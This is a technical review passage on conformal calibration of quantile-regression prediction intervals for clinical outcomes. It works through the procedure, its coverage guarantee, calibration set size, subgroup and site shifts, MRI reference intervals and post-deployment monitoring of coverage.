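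Several results suggest that some undercoverage remains after early stopping. Zhao and colleagues selected the epoch by validation loss and Kivaranovic and colleagues by cross-validation, and both found that the intervals from quantile networks covered too few outcomes. In the house-price experiment of Chung and colleagues, calibration was getting worse while the test loss was still falling. Zhao and colleagues did not train the same networks without early stopping, so their benchmark does not measure how much it helped.

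Weight decay discourages large weights, usually by adding a penalty on their squares to the loss. In linear models, Gibbs and colleagues found that a large enough penalty can restore coverage by itself, but that combining a penalty with a higher quantile level usually gives more accurate coefficients. Coverage alone is a poor basis for choosing the penalty, because a huge penalty that leaves the intercept free gives every patient the same interval boundary and still achieves about the right marginal coverage.

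Raising the quantile level alone restored coverage only when d/n was at most about 0.1. At larger ratios, the boundary was still too low even with the level set close to 1.

*Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a different penalty, designed for new cases that differ from the training data. With almost no penalty, the method overfitted and its coverage fell below the target. A moderate penalty reduced the shortfall, but a very large one made coverage less accurate again.

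Chung and colleagues found mixed results, so the evidence that weight decay helps deep networks is weak. Weight decay can even narrow the intervals if it applies to the constant term of each output. With a standardized outcome, it then pulls both boundaries towards zero, the average outcome. Developers can avoid this by leaving the constant terms out of the penalty.

*With Malice Towards None* (2019) took a more cautious approach than Bai and colleagues. It used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, a weight decay of 0.000001, and a dropout rate of 0.1. Dropout randomly switches off units during training. The paper used cross-validation to choose the number of epochs, up to 1,000. The weight decay was probably too small to have much effect, so most of the regularization would have come from early stopping and dropout.

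*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), which used the same network design, reports that quantile networks occasionally give unnecessarily wide intervals. A developer therefore cannot assume that a regularized network's intervals are too narrow, or widen them by a standard amount. The developer can use a separate calibration set to find which correction, if any, the intervals need.

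## Correcting the intervals with held-out patients

Conformal calibration uses held-out patients to measure how far a network's intervals miss, then widens or narrows every later interval by the same amount. Romano, Patterson and Candès combined it with quantile regression in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, which gave the combined method its name. The corrected intervals have at least the nominal marginal coverage, however badly the network estimated the quantiles, as long as the calibration patients and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. This holds if all the patients are drawn independently from one population, but may not if the calibration patients and new patients come from different hospitals.

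### The procedure

1. Divide the patients at random into a training set and a calibration set of n patients.
2. Train the network on the training set to predict a lower boundary l(x) at τ = α/2 and an upper boundary u(x) at τ = 1 − α/2.
3. For each calibration patient, calculate the score max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let Q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
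5. Give each new patient the interval from l(x) − Q to u(x) + Q.

Each outcome's score is its distance from the nearest boundary of the predicted interval, with a minus sign if the outcome is inside the interval. If the predicted interval is 120 to 140 mmHg, a reading of 151 has a score of 11 and a reading of 134 has a score of −6.

Suppose there are 19 calibration patients, as in Kong's study of CT lesions, and α = 0.1. Their sorted scores, in mmHg, are:

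−14, −13, −11, −10, −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 11

Only 13 of the 19 readings (68%) lie inside their predicted intervals. The rank k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 6. Each interval is therefore widened by 6 mmHg at both ends, so a new patient's predicted interval of 118 to 146 mmHg becomes 112 to 152 mmHg.

If the network's intervals are too wide, Q is negative and the boundaries move inward. With Q = −3, the same interval would become 121 to 143. A predicted interval only 5 mmHg wide would end up with its lower boundary above its upper one, so the software should check for this.

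Code can easily select the wrong rank. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) includes Python code that passes the level k/n to NumPy's quantile function with the option "higher". When k is less than n, this returns the score one rank above the correct one, which in the example is 11 instead of 6. With 1,000 patients the difference is negligible. The paper's code for checking coverage also has a misplaced bracket, which rounds the level up to 1 and always selects the largest score. Sorting the scores and taking the k-th one avoids both errors.

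### Why the guarantee holds

After training, the network is fixed, so the proof concerns only the scores of the n calibration patients and one new patient. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

1. The same formula turns each patient's inputs and outcome into a score. The patients are exchangeable, so their n + 1 scores are too.
2. Every ordering of exchangeable scores is equally likely. The new patient's score therefore has the same chance, 1/(n + 1), of taking each rank from 1 to n + 1.
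3. The new outcome y lies inside the corrected interval when l(x) − Q ≤ y ≤ u(x) + Q. This is the same as requiring both l(x) − y and y − u(x) to be at most Q, so the outcome is covered exactly when the new score is at most Q.
4. Q is the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score is below it exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are smaller than the new one, which means that the new score has rank k or lower among all n + 1.
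5. The probability of this is k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 19 calibration patients, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Ties between scores can only increase it, so the lower limit always holds.

The "+ 1" in the rank accounts for the new patient, and it matters most when the calibration set is small. With 10 calibration patients, the 9th smallest score is at least as large as 90% of the scores, but a new patient's score has only a 9/11 (82%) chance of falling below it. With the "+ 1", the rank is 10, and the chance rises to 10/11 (91%).

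When α is less than 1/(n + 1), k is greater than n and no score has that rank, so the corrected interval is infinitely wide, as Pasche, Lam and Engelke explain in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025). A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration patients, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. Pasche and colleagues obtain finite intervals from smaller sets by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest scores. The coverage then depends on how well that distribution fits the tail of the scores.

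The proof does not require the network to be accurate, so even a network that ignored its inputs would get the right marginal coverage. But the correction does not equalize coverage between patients. Adding 6 mmHg at each end widens an 8 mmHg interval to 20 mmHg and a 50 mmHg interval to 62 mmHg. If the original intervals were too narrow only for patients with variable blood pressure, patients with steady blood pressure would now have wider intervals than they need, and those with variable blood pressure might still have too little coverage.

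Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, compared three corrections on 12 data sets: adding a constant, widening each interval in proportion to its width, and the method of Kivaranovic and colleagues, which scales the correction by the distance between the median and each boundary. Adding a constant gave the narrowest intervals on average on all 12, with similar coverage. Scaling by the distance from the median sometimes produced extremely wide intervals, because that distance can be close to zero.

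### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90% coverage guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A hospital uses intervals corrected with only one of those sets, and their coverage may be higher or lower than 90%.

The size of this variation has a simple form when patients are independent and scores are continuous. Each calibration score then lies at a random percentile of the population's scores, and the coverage achieved is the k-th smallest of n random percentiles. This follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which is exact when (n + 1)α is a whole number and very close otherwise. For 90% intervals:

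| Calibration patients | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.1% |

With 19 held-out patients, there is an 8% chance that coverage is below 80%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that, in general, the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, and that the lower tail of this distribution determines how often a calibration set gives unusually low coverage.

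Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) calculates that about 96% of calibration sets of this size give coverage between 88% and 92%. Many clinical studies have fewer than 1,000 patients in total, so they cannot set aside that many for calibration.

A developer with fewer patients can choose a higher rank. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) fixes a minimum acceptable coverage and uses the beta distribution to find the lowest rank that achieves it with a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, 100 calibration patients require the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. This raises average coverage to 95% and widens the intervals. With 1,000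 patients, average coverage rises only to about 91.5%. With fewer than 29 patients, even the largest score cannot provide 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage.

This seems a better guarantee for a small clinical study, because it applies to the one set of intervals that the hospital will use. The paper's software does the calculation. Anyone coding it from the paper will need to correct the printed equation, which sets the probability of falling short equal to the confidence level instead of one minus that level.

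*Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) extends the theory with high-probability bounds on the conditional coverage and width of intervals built from one training set and one calibration set. The bounds separate the effects of inaccurate quantiles, sampling error in Q and rounding of the rank.

Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether the code is correct. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest saving the scores of all calibration and test cases, randomly splitting them many times, and recalculating Q and the coverage each time. The average coverage should be close to 90%. Coverage in individual splits will vary more than in the table because the test set is finite too. With 100 calibration patients and 200 test patients, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 3.6 points, so a single result of 86% would not be evidence of a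 bug.

### Dividing patients between training and calibration

Patients in the calibration set can't be used for training. Sesia and Candès trained on between 10% and 98% of the development data. When the training share was small, the network estimated the quantiles poorly and the intervals adapted less to each case. When it was close to 100%, the intervals were sometimes narrower on average, but coverage varied more. They found that 70% to 90% was a reasonable compromise on all their data sets.

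The right share of patients to use for training also depends on the total number. With 500 patients, training on 80% leaves 100 for calibration, and the chance of coverage below 85% is 6%. Training on 60% leaves 200 and lowers this chance to 1.5%. A developer who needs dependable coverage might reasonably accept slightly wider intervals in return. On the concrete-strength data, which have only 1,030 cases, the best-performing setup's coverage averaged 87.5% over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points.

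The calibration set affects the width of the intervals as well as their coverage. In simulations, *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) used the true quantile functions and varied only the number of calibration cases, from 100 to 3,000. The interval widths came steadily closer to the ideal as the number of cases increased.

When data are too scarce to divide, Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser suggest cross-validation methods in *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025). One of these, the jackknife+, leaves out each patient in turn and uses the resulting errors to build the interval. It guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α rather than 1 − α, so the coverage of a nominal 90% interval could be as low as 80%. It also requires training one network per patient, which is practical only for small networks.

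### How well the correction works

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* tested the method on 11 data sets, with 20 random splits of each and a target of 90%. Three of the data sets came from a medical expenditure survey, but none involved clinical measurements. The corrected methods used half of the development data for training and half for calibration, while the uncorrected ones trained on all of it. Lengths are in multiples of the average absolute outcome:

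| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 88.51% | 1.49 |
| Quantile network, corrected | 90.05% | 1.40 |
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 92.62% | 2.23 |
| Quantile forest, corrected | 90.33% | 1.41 |
| Mean network with one conformal margin | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Mean network with locally scaled margins | 89.95% | 1.81 |

The fifth method uses the absolute errors of a mean prediction as its scores, so every case gets the same margin. The intervals from corrected quantile networks were 35% shorter on average, because their width could vary with the inputs.

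The sixth method also varies the margin, using a second network to predict the size of the first network's error. The second network has to learn from the training cases, where the errors are too small because the first network was fitted to those outcomes. The quantile network avoids this problem by estimating the interval's boundaries directly.

The corrected quantile networks had shorter intervals than the uncorrected ones, even though they had higher coverage and half as much training data. This is partly because the correction narrows intervals on data sets where they are too wide. According to the paper, calibration also lets the developer tune the quantile levels. Cross-validation on the training set tended to choose levels that would give less than 90% coverage by themselves, and the correction then made up the difference. Crossed quantiles explain a little more of the gap in length,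 since removing them reduced the average from 1.40 to 1.35 with the correction and from 1.49 to 1.41 without it.

When data are plentiful and the problem is simple, the correction can be very small. MathWorks' *Create Prediction Intervals Using Split Conformal Prediction*, a worked MATLAB example, simulates 20,000 cases with one input and uses 8,000 for training, 8,000 for calibration and 4,000 for testing. Q was only 0.05, although the noise had a standard deviation of up to about 3.5. In the test set, 9.65% of outcomes fell outside their 90% intervals.

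### Guaranteeing each end separately

The standard correction controls the total share of misses, which can still fall mostly at one end. In the earlier example, network B's 90% intervals missed 1% of blood pressure readings at the lower end and 9% at the upper end. Its total coverage was already 90%, so the correction would leave these intervals almost unchanged.

To control the two ends separately, the developer calculates two scores for each calibration patient, l(x) − y and y − u(x), and sorts each list. The correction for each end is the score in its list with rank (n + 1)(1 − α/2), rounded up. Applying the earlier proof to each list shows that, on average, at most α/2 of outcomes fall beyond each end. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* states this result with the ordinary 1 − α/2 quantile of the scores, but the proof holds only with the slightly higher rank.

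Correcting each end of the interval separately increased the average length of the corrected network intervals from 1.40 to 1.58, or 13%, with about the same coverage. Each end has to meet its own target, so a surplus at one end cannot make up for a shortfall at the other. The minimum number of calibration patients also rises, from 9 to 19 for a 90% interval.

The extra width is worthwhile when clinicians will act on both boundaries and the consequences of a miss differ between them. For predicted blood glucose, a value below the interval might mean dangerous hypoglycaemia, while a value above it might only call for a later adjustment of insulin. A total miss rate of 10% could then include too many of the more dangerous misses. If clinicians use the interval only as a general guide to uncertainty, the standard correction is probably sufficient.

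If only one end of the interval matters, a one-sided limit is better. Pasche and colleagues use the single score y − u(x) for the case where only high values are dangerous. A clinic that wants to rule out very high blood pressure could train the network at τ = 0.95 and calibrate only that boundary, with α = 0.05. The clinic would get the same guarantee for the upper boundary without correcting a lower boundary it does not use.

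### Several records from one patient

Clinical data sets often contain several records per patient, and dividing the records at random can invalidate the guarantee. If some of a patient's readings are in the training set and others are in the calibration set, the network may have learned what is normal for that patient. The calibration scores will then tend to be smaller than a new patient's, so the correction will tend to be too small. All of a patient's records must therefore go into the same set.

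Even then, readings from the same patient tend to resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with a reading from someone new. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) solves this by giving every calibration patient the same total weight. With K patients, each of a patient's N readings gets a weight of 1/((K + 1)N). The remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) goes to a score of infinity that stands in for the new patient. Q is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α.

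With 19 patients and 10 readings from each, every reading has a weight of 1/200, so Q is the 180th smallest of the 190 scores. Treating the readings as 190 separate patients would make Q the 172nd smallest, and the intervals would usually be too narrow. The weighted method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for a reading from a new patient if the order of each patient's readings does not matter. A steadily worsening disease would violate this condition if the calibration readings came from earlier stages than the new ones.

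A simpler option is to choose one reading at random from each calibration patient and follow the ordinary procedure. This keeps the guarantee but discards data, so Q depends partly on the random choice of readings.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predicting another reading for a known patient from predicting one for a new patient. For a known patient, earlier readings alone can calibrate the interval if there are enough of them and they are exchangeable with later ones. A developer should decide which task the model is for before dividing the data.

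### Reusing the calibration set

Tuning the network on the training set, for example by cross-validation, does not affect the guarantee, but using the calibration set to choose between networks does, because a network's corrected intervals may be the narrowest partly by luck.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured this on data about protein structure. They trained 400 versions of a quantile forest and chose the one with the narrowest 90% intervals, using 500 held-out cases:

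| How the held-out cases were used | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Same cases for choosing and calibrating | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Separate cases for choosing and calibrating | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Same cases, with the paper's correction | 89.9% | 14.18 |

The drop of about two points is modest, but in simulations with only 100 held-out cases it was much larger and grew with the number of models. The paper's correction includes the new case when choosing the model, so the choice treats all n + 1 cases alike. Most developers will find it easier to choose the model by its loss on validation patients and leave the calibration set untouched until the end.

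The same problem arises if a developer finds the 90% intervals too wide and switches to 80%. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that the guarantee assumes the coverage level was fixed in advance. One solution is to choose the level by looking at interval widths in a separate group of patients before calibrating.

### Tied outcomes

Ties between scores make the corrected intervals cover too many outcomes. This happened with the quantile forests on two data sets of Facebook comment counts in the benchmark above.

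Ties can arise when many patients share an outcome, such as zero days in hospital. If the lower boundary is also zero for these patients, each has a score of exactly 0. If 70 of 100 calibration patients have negative scores, 25 have a score of 0 and 5 have positive scores, the 91st smallest score is 0. The corrected intervals then cover 95 of the 100 patients. Moving the boundaries inward even slightly would exclude all 25 tied patients and reduce coverage to 70%.

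*Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) describes how to obtain exact coverage by choosing the cutoff partly at random. This helps compare methods fairly, since otherwise one method may have wider intervals only because of ties or rounding. It is less suitable for patient care, where two identical patients could get different intervals by chance. For an outcome with many zeros, it might be better to predict the probability of zero separately and report an interval only for the remaining values.

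## When coverage fails for a subgroup or a new hospital

Conformal calibration controls only the average coverage across all patients, which can hide poor coverage in a subgroup. If 80% of a clinic's patients have 93% coverage and the other 20% have 78%, overall coverage is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 78% = 90%. Outcomes still fall outside the interval about three times as often in the smaller group (22% versus 7%).

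Suppose another hospital adopts the model, and half of its patients belong to the group with poor coverage. Overall coverage there will be only 85.5%, even if coverage within each group is unchanged.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

The ideal guarantee would be 90% coverage for every combination of inputs, whatever the distribution of outcomes. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that when inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must give almost every patient an interval of infinite expected width. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Practically no calibration patient has exactly the same inputs as the new one. Similar patients are informative only if outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, and a method cannot rely on that smoothness if its guarantee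 must hold for every distribution.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee: at least 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however someone defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to use 99% intervals. At most 1% of all patients then have outcomes outside their intervals, so even if these patients all belonged to one group of the minimum size, they would make up only 10% of it. They proved that no method can do substantially better. For bell-shaped outcomes with the same spread for everyone, 99% intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals. Extending the guarantee to groups as small as 1% of patients would make the intervals about twice as wide as 90% intervals.

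These results rule out a guarantee of conditional coverage, but quantile regression can still come close to it in practice if outcomes change smoothly with the inputs and there are enough training patients.

A developer can also guarantee coverage for a limited list of groups named in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a correction for each one and give each patient the largest correction from the patient's groups. In theory, the list can include every sufficiently large group of patients with similar inputs, as long as calibration patients far outnumber the input variables. However, finding the largest correction over so many groups may take too much computation.

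### Calibrating within named groups

The simplest remedy, from *With Malice Towards None*, is to train one network on all patients but calculate a separate correction for each group from only that group's calibration patients. The proof for conformal calibration then applies within each group, so every group has at least 90% coverage on average over calibration sets.

The main drawback of calibrating each group separately is the number of patients it requires. With 200 calibration patients in a group, the standard deviation of its coverage is about 2 percentage points, so ten groups would need 2,000 patients for the same precision. The hospital must also record group membership for every new patient, which can be difficult for attributes such as race.

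The paper tested the method on a US survey of 15,656 people, predicting the logarithm of a score for their use of medical services. The target was 90% coverage, and the results are averages over 40 random splits:

| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Width, non-white | Width, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network, one correction | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Mean network, correction by group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
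| Quantile network, one correction | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile network, correction by group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

The quantile network had nearly equal coverage across groups even with a single correction, because it had learned to give white participants wider intervals. Correcting by group made a much larger difference for the mean network, which gave everyone intervals of the same width. Training a separate quantile network for each group produced slightly wider intervals than training one on everyone, probably because each network had less data.

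Two groups can have equal coverage while one gets wider, less useful intervals. The paper argues that developers should report and investigate differences in width, since more data or better inputs for the group with wider intervals might reduce the gap. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes a different standard, which compares people with the same outcome, such as equally high blood pressure, and requires equal coverage across groups among them. The two standards are generally incompatible, so the developer has to choose between them.

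A correction for women can achieve 90% coverage among women overall but much less among women over 80, because coverage within a named group is still an average. *Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression* (Alaa, Hussain and Sontag, 2023) addresses this by reporting the group along with the interval. In its example, a patient's kidney function will probably decline by 1.8 to 5.2 mL/min over three years. The clinician would also see a description of the similar patients among whom such intervals are right 95% of the time, and could judge whether this patient resembles them.

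### Penalizing a link between width and coverage

Orthogonal quantile regression tries to improve conditional coverage without a list of groups. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, start from a property of correct intervals. If every patient has 90% coverage, then patients with wide intervals and patients with narrow ones have the same coverage, so width and coverage are independent. They therefore train the network on:

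quantile loss + γ × |correlation between width and coverage|

Coverage here is 1 if a patient's outcome is inside the interval and 0 otherwise, and training uses a smooth approximation of it. The developer chooses the weight γ. The true quantiles still minimize the expected total loss, because they minimize the first term and make the second zero.

In a simulation with 50 inputs and 5,040 training cases, 20% of the cases belonged to a minority group with more variable outcomes. The target was again 90%:

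| Training | Coverage, majority | Coverage, minority | Width, majority | Width, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantile loss | 79.6% | 66.3% | 1.59 | 6.45 |
| With the penalty | 87.2% | 82.6% | 1.62 | 9.18 |

Coverage for the majority rose by nearly 8 points with almost no increase in width, so the penalty must have placed the interval boundaries better. It also delayed overfitting, which allowed longer training.

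Results on nine real data sets were less consistent. After conformal calibration, both methods had about 90% marginal coverage, but the penalized intervals were wider on all nine. Feldman and colleagues searched for the region of inputs with the lowest coverage and compared coverage there with overall coverage. The penalty reduced the gap between the two on six data sets. Three of these were panels of the medical expenditure survey, where the gap fell by 33% to 59% and the intervals became 12% to 15% wider. The gap grew on the remaining three of the nine, and on one of those, which contains ship engine data, the intervals also became nearly three times as wide.

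The penalty on correlation between interval width and coverage can miss failures. If two groups receive intervals of the same width but have 93% and 78% coverage, width and coverage are uncorrelated, so the penalty is zero. The method also needs large training batches, because a batch of 32 patients would contain only about three outcomes outside a 90% interval, too few to estimate a correlation. Since the method does not guarantee coverage for any group, Feldman and colleagues suggest combining it with calibration by group.

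### Intervals conditioned on the prediction

Another approach groups patients by the model's own prediction. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PICPIs*, published in September, define a prediction-interval-conditional prediction interval as a range I that satisfies:

E[Y | p(X) ∈ I] ∈ I

Here p(X) is the model's predicted average. The range 130 to 138 mmHg is a PICPI if patients with predictions between 130 and 138 have an average outcome between 130 and 138. Despite its name, a PICPI does not describe the range of individual outcomes, which could run from 100 to 170. It checks the point prediction and cannot replace a 90% prediction interval.

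To find these ranges, the algorithm tries every range on a grid and calculates the average outcome of the calibration patients whose predictions fall within it. It accepts the range if this average is far enough from both ends, then gives each new patient the shortest accepted range that contains the prediction. For outcomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the required distance from each end is:

2√(ln(K²/δ) / m)

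K is the number of grid steps, m is the number of calibration patients in the range, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one range is wrong. With K = 20 and δ = 0.05, a range must span at least 60% of the outcome's full scale if it contains 400 patients and at least 12% if it contains 10,000, so few clinical studies are large enough for useful ranges.

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues use a version without this margin. It gives narrower ranges but loses the guarantee, and the narrowest ranges failed more often on new data. In a simulation of yes-or-no outcomes, the ranges averaged 0.11 in width and contained the true probability in 79% of cases. All the main experiments used simulated data, so the method's value for patients is unknown.

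A developer who wants 90% coverage of individual outcomes among patients with similar predictions can get it more directly by calibrating separately within bands of predicted blood pressure, such as below 120, 120 to 139, and 140 or above. The developer has to fix these bands beforehand.

### Reweighting for a different mix of patients

Covariate shift occurs when a new hospital has a different mix of patients, for example older or sicker ones, but patients with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the coverage guarantee by giving more weight to calibration patients who resemble those at the new hospital. Each patient's weight w(x) is the frequency of inputs x at the new hospital divided by their frequency at the old one.

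Suppose the calibration set has 100 patients, 80 from the larger group in the opening example and 20 from the smaller one, and the new hospital's patients are split evenly between the two groups. Each calibration patient in the larger group gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each in the smaller group gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each group has a total weight of 50. The developer finds Q as in the weighted method for repeated readings, with the new patient's own weight placed on a score of infinity. This restores overall coverage at the new hospital, but coverage can still differ between the groups.

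With more inputs, the developer can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish the two hospitals' patients. If the classifier gives a patient a probability p of coming from the new hospital, the weight is p/(1 − p). This requires inputs from the new hospital but no outcomes. If the hospitals differ only in their proportion of women, the developer needs only the two proportions to calculate the weights.

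Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise with five inputs, using a linear model with one margin for all cases. When they changed the mix of test cases, coverage of 90% intervals fell to 82.2%. Reweighting raised it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. This was a favourable test, because one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights had exactly the right form for the shift. Estimating weights from hundreds of clinical variables or an image would be much harder.

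Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common formula for the effective number of patients, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 64 instead of 100 in the example above. Some theoretical bounds are far more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case with a maximum weight of 21, in which such bounds divide the effective size of the calibration set by 21.

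If the new patient's weight is more than 10% of the total, the 90% interval is infinite. In the example, that means a weight above about 11. Reweighting cannot help patients of a kind that never appears in the calibration set, because their weight would be infinite.

### When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes

Reweighting assumes that patients with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals. Suppose the network's inputs are age, sex and medication, and the new hospital's blood pressure monitors read 8 mmHg higher. If the mix of patients is the same, every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. If readings for patients with the same inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, correct 90% intervals from the original hospital would cover about 85% of readings at the new one, with about 13% above the interval and 1.5%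 below it.

A change in medical practice can have a similar effect. If a new guideline leads doctors to treat high blood pressure earlier, patients with the same inputs will have lower readings than before. In both cases the hospital needs local outcomes to detect and correct the error. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes weights for one special case, in which outcomes become more or less common but patients with the same outcome still have the same distribution of inputs. Miscalibrated monitors and new treatment policies generally don't fit this case.

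### Recalibrating MRI intervals on local scans

Chen, Seidlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples*, measured how badly a change of scanner can affect reference intervals. A reference interval is the range that should contain a stated share of healthy people's measurements, here given their age and sex. The intervals were for the thickness of the right entorhinal cortex, a brain region that thins early in Alzheimer's disease. They modelled it with additive quantile regression and with GAMLSS, a regression method that models the centre, spread and shape of a distribution. Neither method is a neural network, but the paper's correction for new samples uses only the interval boundaries, so it would work the same way for one.

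The ReForm method keeps the original model and applies conformal calibration with healthy people from the new site, correcting the lower and upper ends of the interval separately. This is valid even though the training data come from elsewhere, because the proof requires only that the people used for calibration and the new patients be exchangeable. The new site does not need the original data, so patient records don't have to be shared.

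In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues fitted GAMLSS intervals to 1,032 healthy people scanned at a magnetic field strength of 1.0 tesla, and applied them to healthy people in another study scanned at 3.0 tesla. These are medians over 1,000 random draws for 95% intervals:

| Method | Local scans used | Healthy scans outside | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intervals | 0 | 53.8% | 46.2% |
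| New model fitted to local scans | 40 | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| ReForm | 40 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| New model fitted to local scans | 400 | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| ReForm | 400 | 4.5% | 95.5% |

The original intervals would have marked more than half of healthy people as abnormal. Forty local scans were enough to correct this on average, but the share of healthy scans outside the corrected intervals ranged from 2.2% to 6.5% in the middle half of draws. In theory, if the intervals have similar widths, the chance that more than 10% of healthy scans fall outside is about 8% after calibration on 40 scans and 3.5% after calibration on 80.

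Chen and colleagues recommend about 40 local cases for 90% intervals, 80 for 95% intervals and at least 120 for 99% intervals. However, 120 cases are too few to guarantee 99% coverage, which requires at least 199 because each end may miss only 0.5%. With fewer, ReForm uses the most extreme error at each end, so with n cases an average of about 2/(n + 1) of healthy scans fall outside the interval. This is 1.7% for 120 cases and 4.9% for 40. The experiment found a median close to this with 40 cases, at 4.0%. One passage of the paper also gives the level for each end as 1 − α, but it should be 1 − α/2.

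In the second experiment, both sets of scans came from the same study but were taken on scanners of different strengths, 1.5 and 3.0 tesla. The original 99% intervals missed 3.4% of healthy scans, and calibration on 400 local scans reduced this to 1.1%. Chen and colleagues also tried ComBatLS, which rescales measurements from different scanners to have matching averages and spreads. Even with 400 local scans, its 95% intervals missed 8.0% of healthy scans, compared with 4.5% for ReForm, probably because matching the average and spread does not necessarily match the tails.

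In the third experiment, intervals from 22 sites were instead too wide for the new site, so they flagged few people with Alzheimer's disease. The original 95% intervals flagged a median of 8.5% of 199 patients, and ReForm with 200 healthy local scans raised this to 20.6%. A model with an adjustment for each site did about as well, at 20.1%, and was much more reliable with only 20 local scans, so it seems preferable when data from many sites are available but local scans are scarce. Even after correction, about four in five patients with Alzheimer's disease had a thickness inside the interval, so the interval would be a poor diagnostic test by itself.

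These experiments cover only one brain measurement in a few studies. ReForm also moves each boundary by the same amount for everyone, so it cannot correct an error that varies with age. Chen and colleagues measured coverage over all ages and both sexes together, so coverage could still be poor in some age groups.

### Monitoring a deployed model

Correct intervals can become wrong later if the hospital replaces a scanner, updates software or changes its treatment policy. A basic monitoring procedure is:

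1. Before clinicians use the intervals, check them on local patients. For laboratory reference intervals, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute recommends testing a new sample against a preset tolerance for the share outside.
2. Store each patient's interval with the date, site, device, software version and patient group.
3. When the outcome arrives, record whether it was below, inside or above the interval.
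4. Calculate the shares below and above for each site and group, for example after every 200 outcomes.
5. If either share crosses a preset limit, look for the cause and check whether the next patients show the same problem.
6. If the problem persists, recalibrate on patients from after the change, then test the new intervals on later patients.

With a 90% interval, about ten of 200 independent outcomes should fall above the interval. An alarm set to go off at 19 would do so falsely in about 0.6% of checks. If the monitors started reading 8 mmHg too high, as in the example above, this alarm would detect the problem about 95% of the time. An alarm set at 32 total misses, above or below the interval, has a similar false alarm rate but would detect the problem only about 35% of the time, because fewer outcomes would fall below the interval, partly offsetting the increase above it.

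Very few misses should also prompt an investigation, since the intervals may be too wide to be useful. Three or fewer misses on one side among 200 outcomes would occur by chance in about 0.9% of checks.

A hospital group that checks high misses at ten sites every month makes 120 checks a year and can expect about 0.7 false alarms, even if nothing has changed. This is why an investigation comes before any recalibration in step 5. Small groups may take years to reach 200 outcomes, in which case the hospital will have to accept a less sensitive check or combine similar sites.

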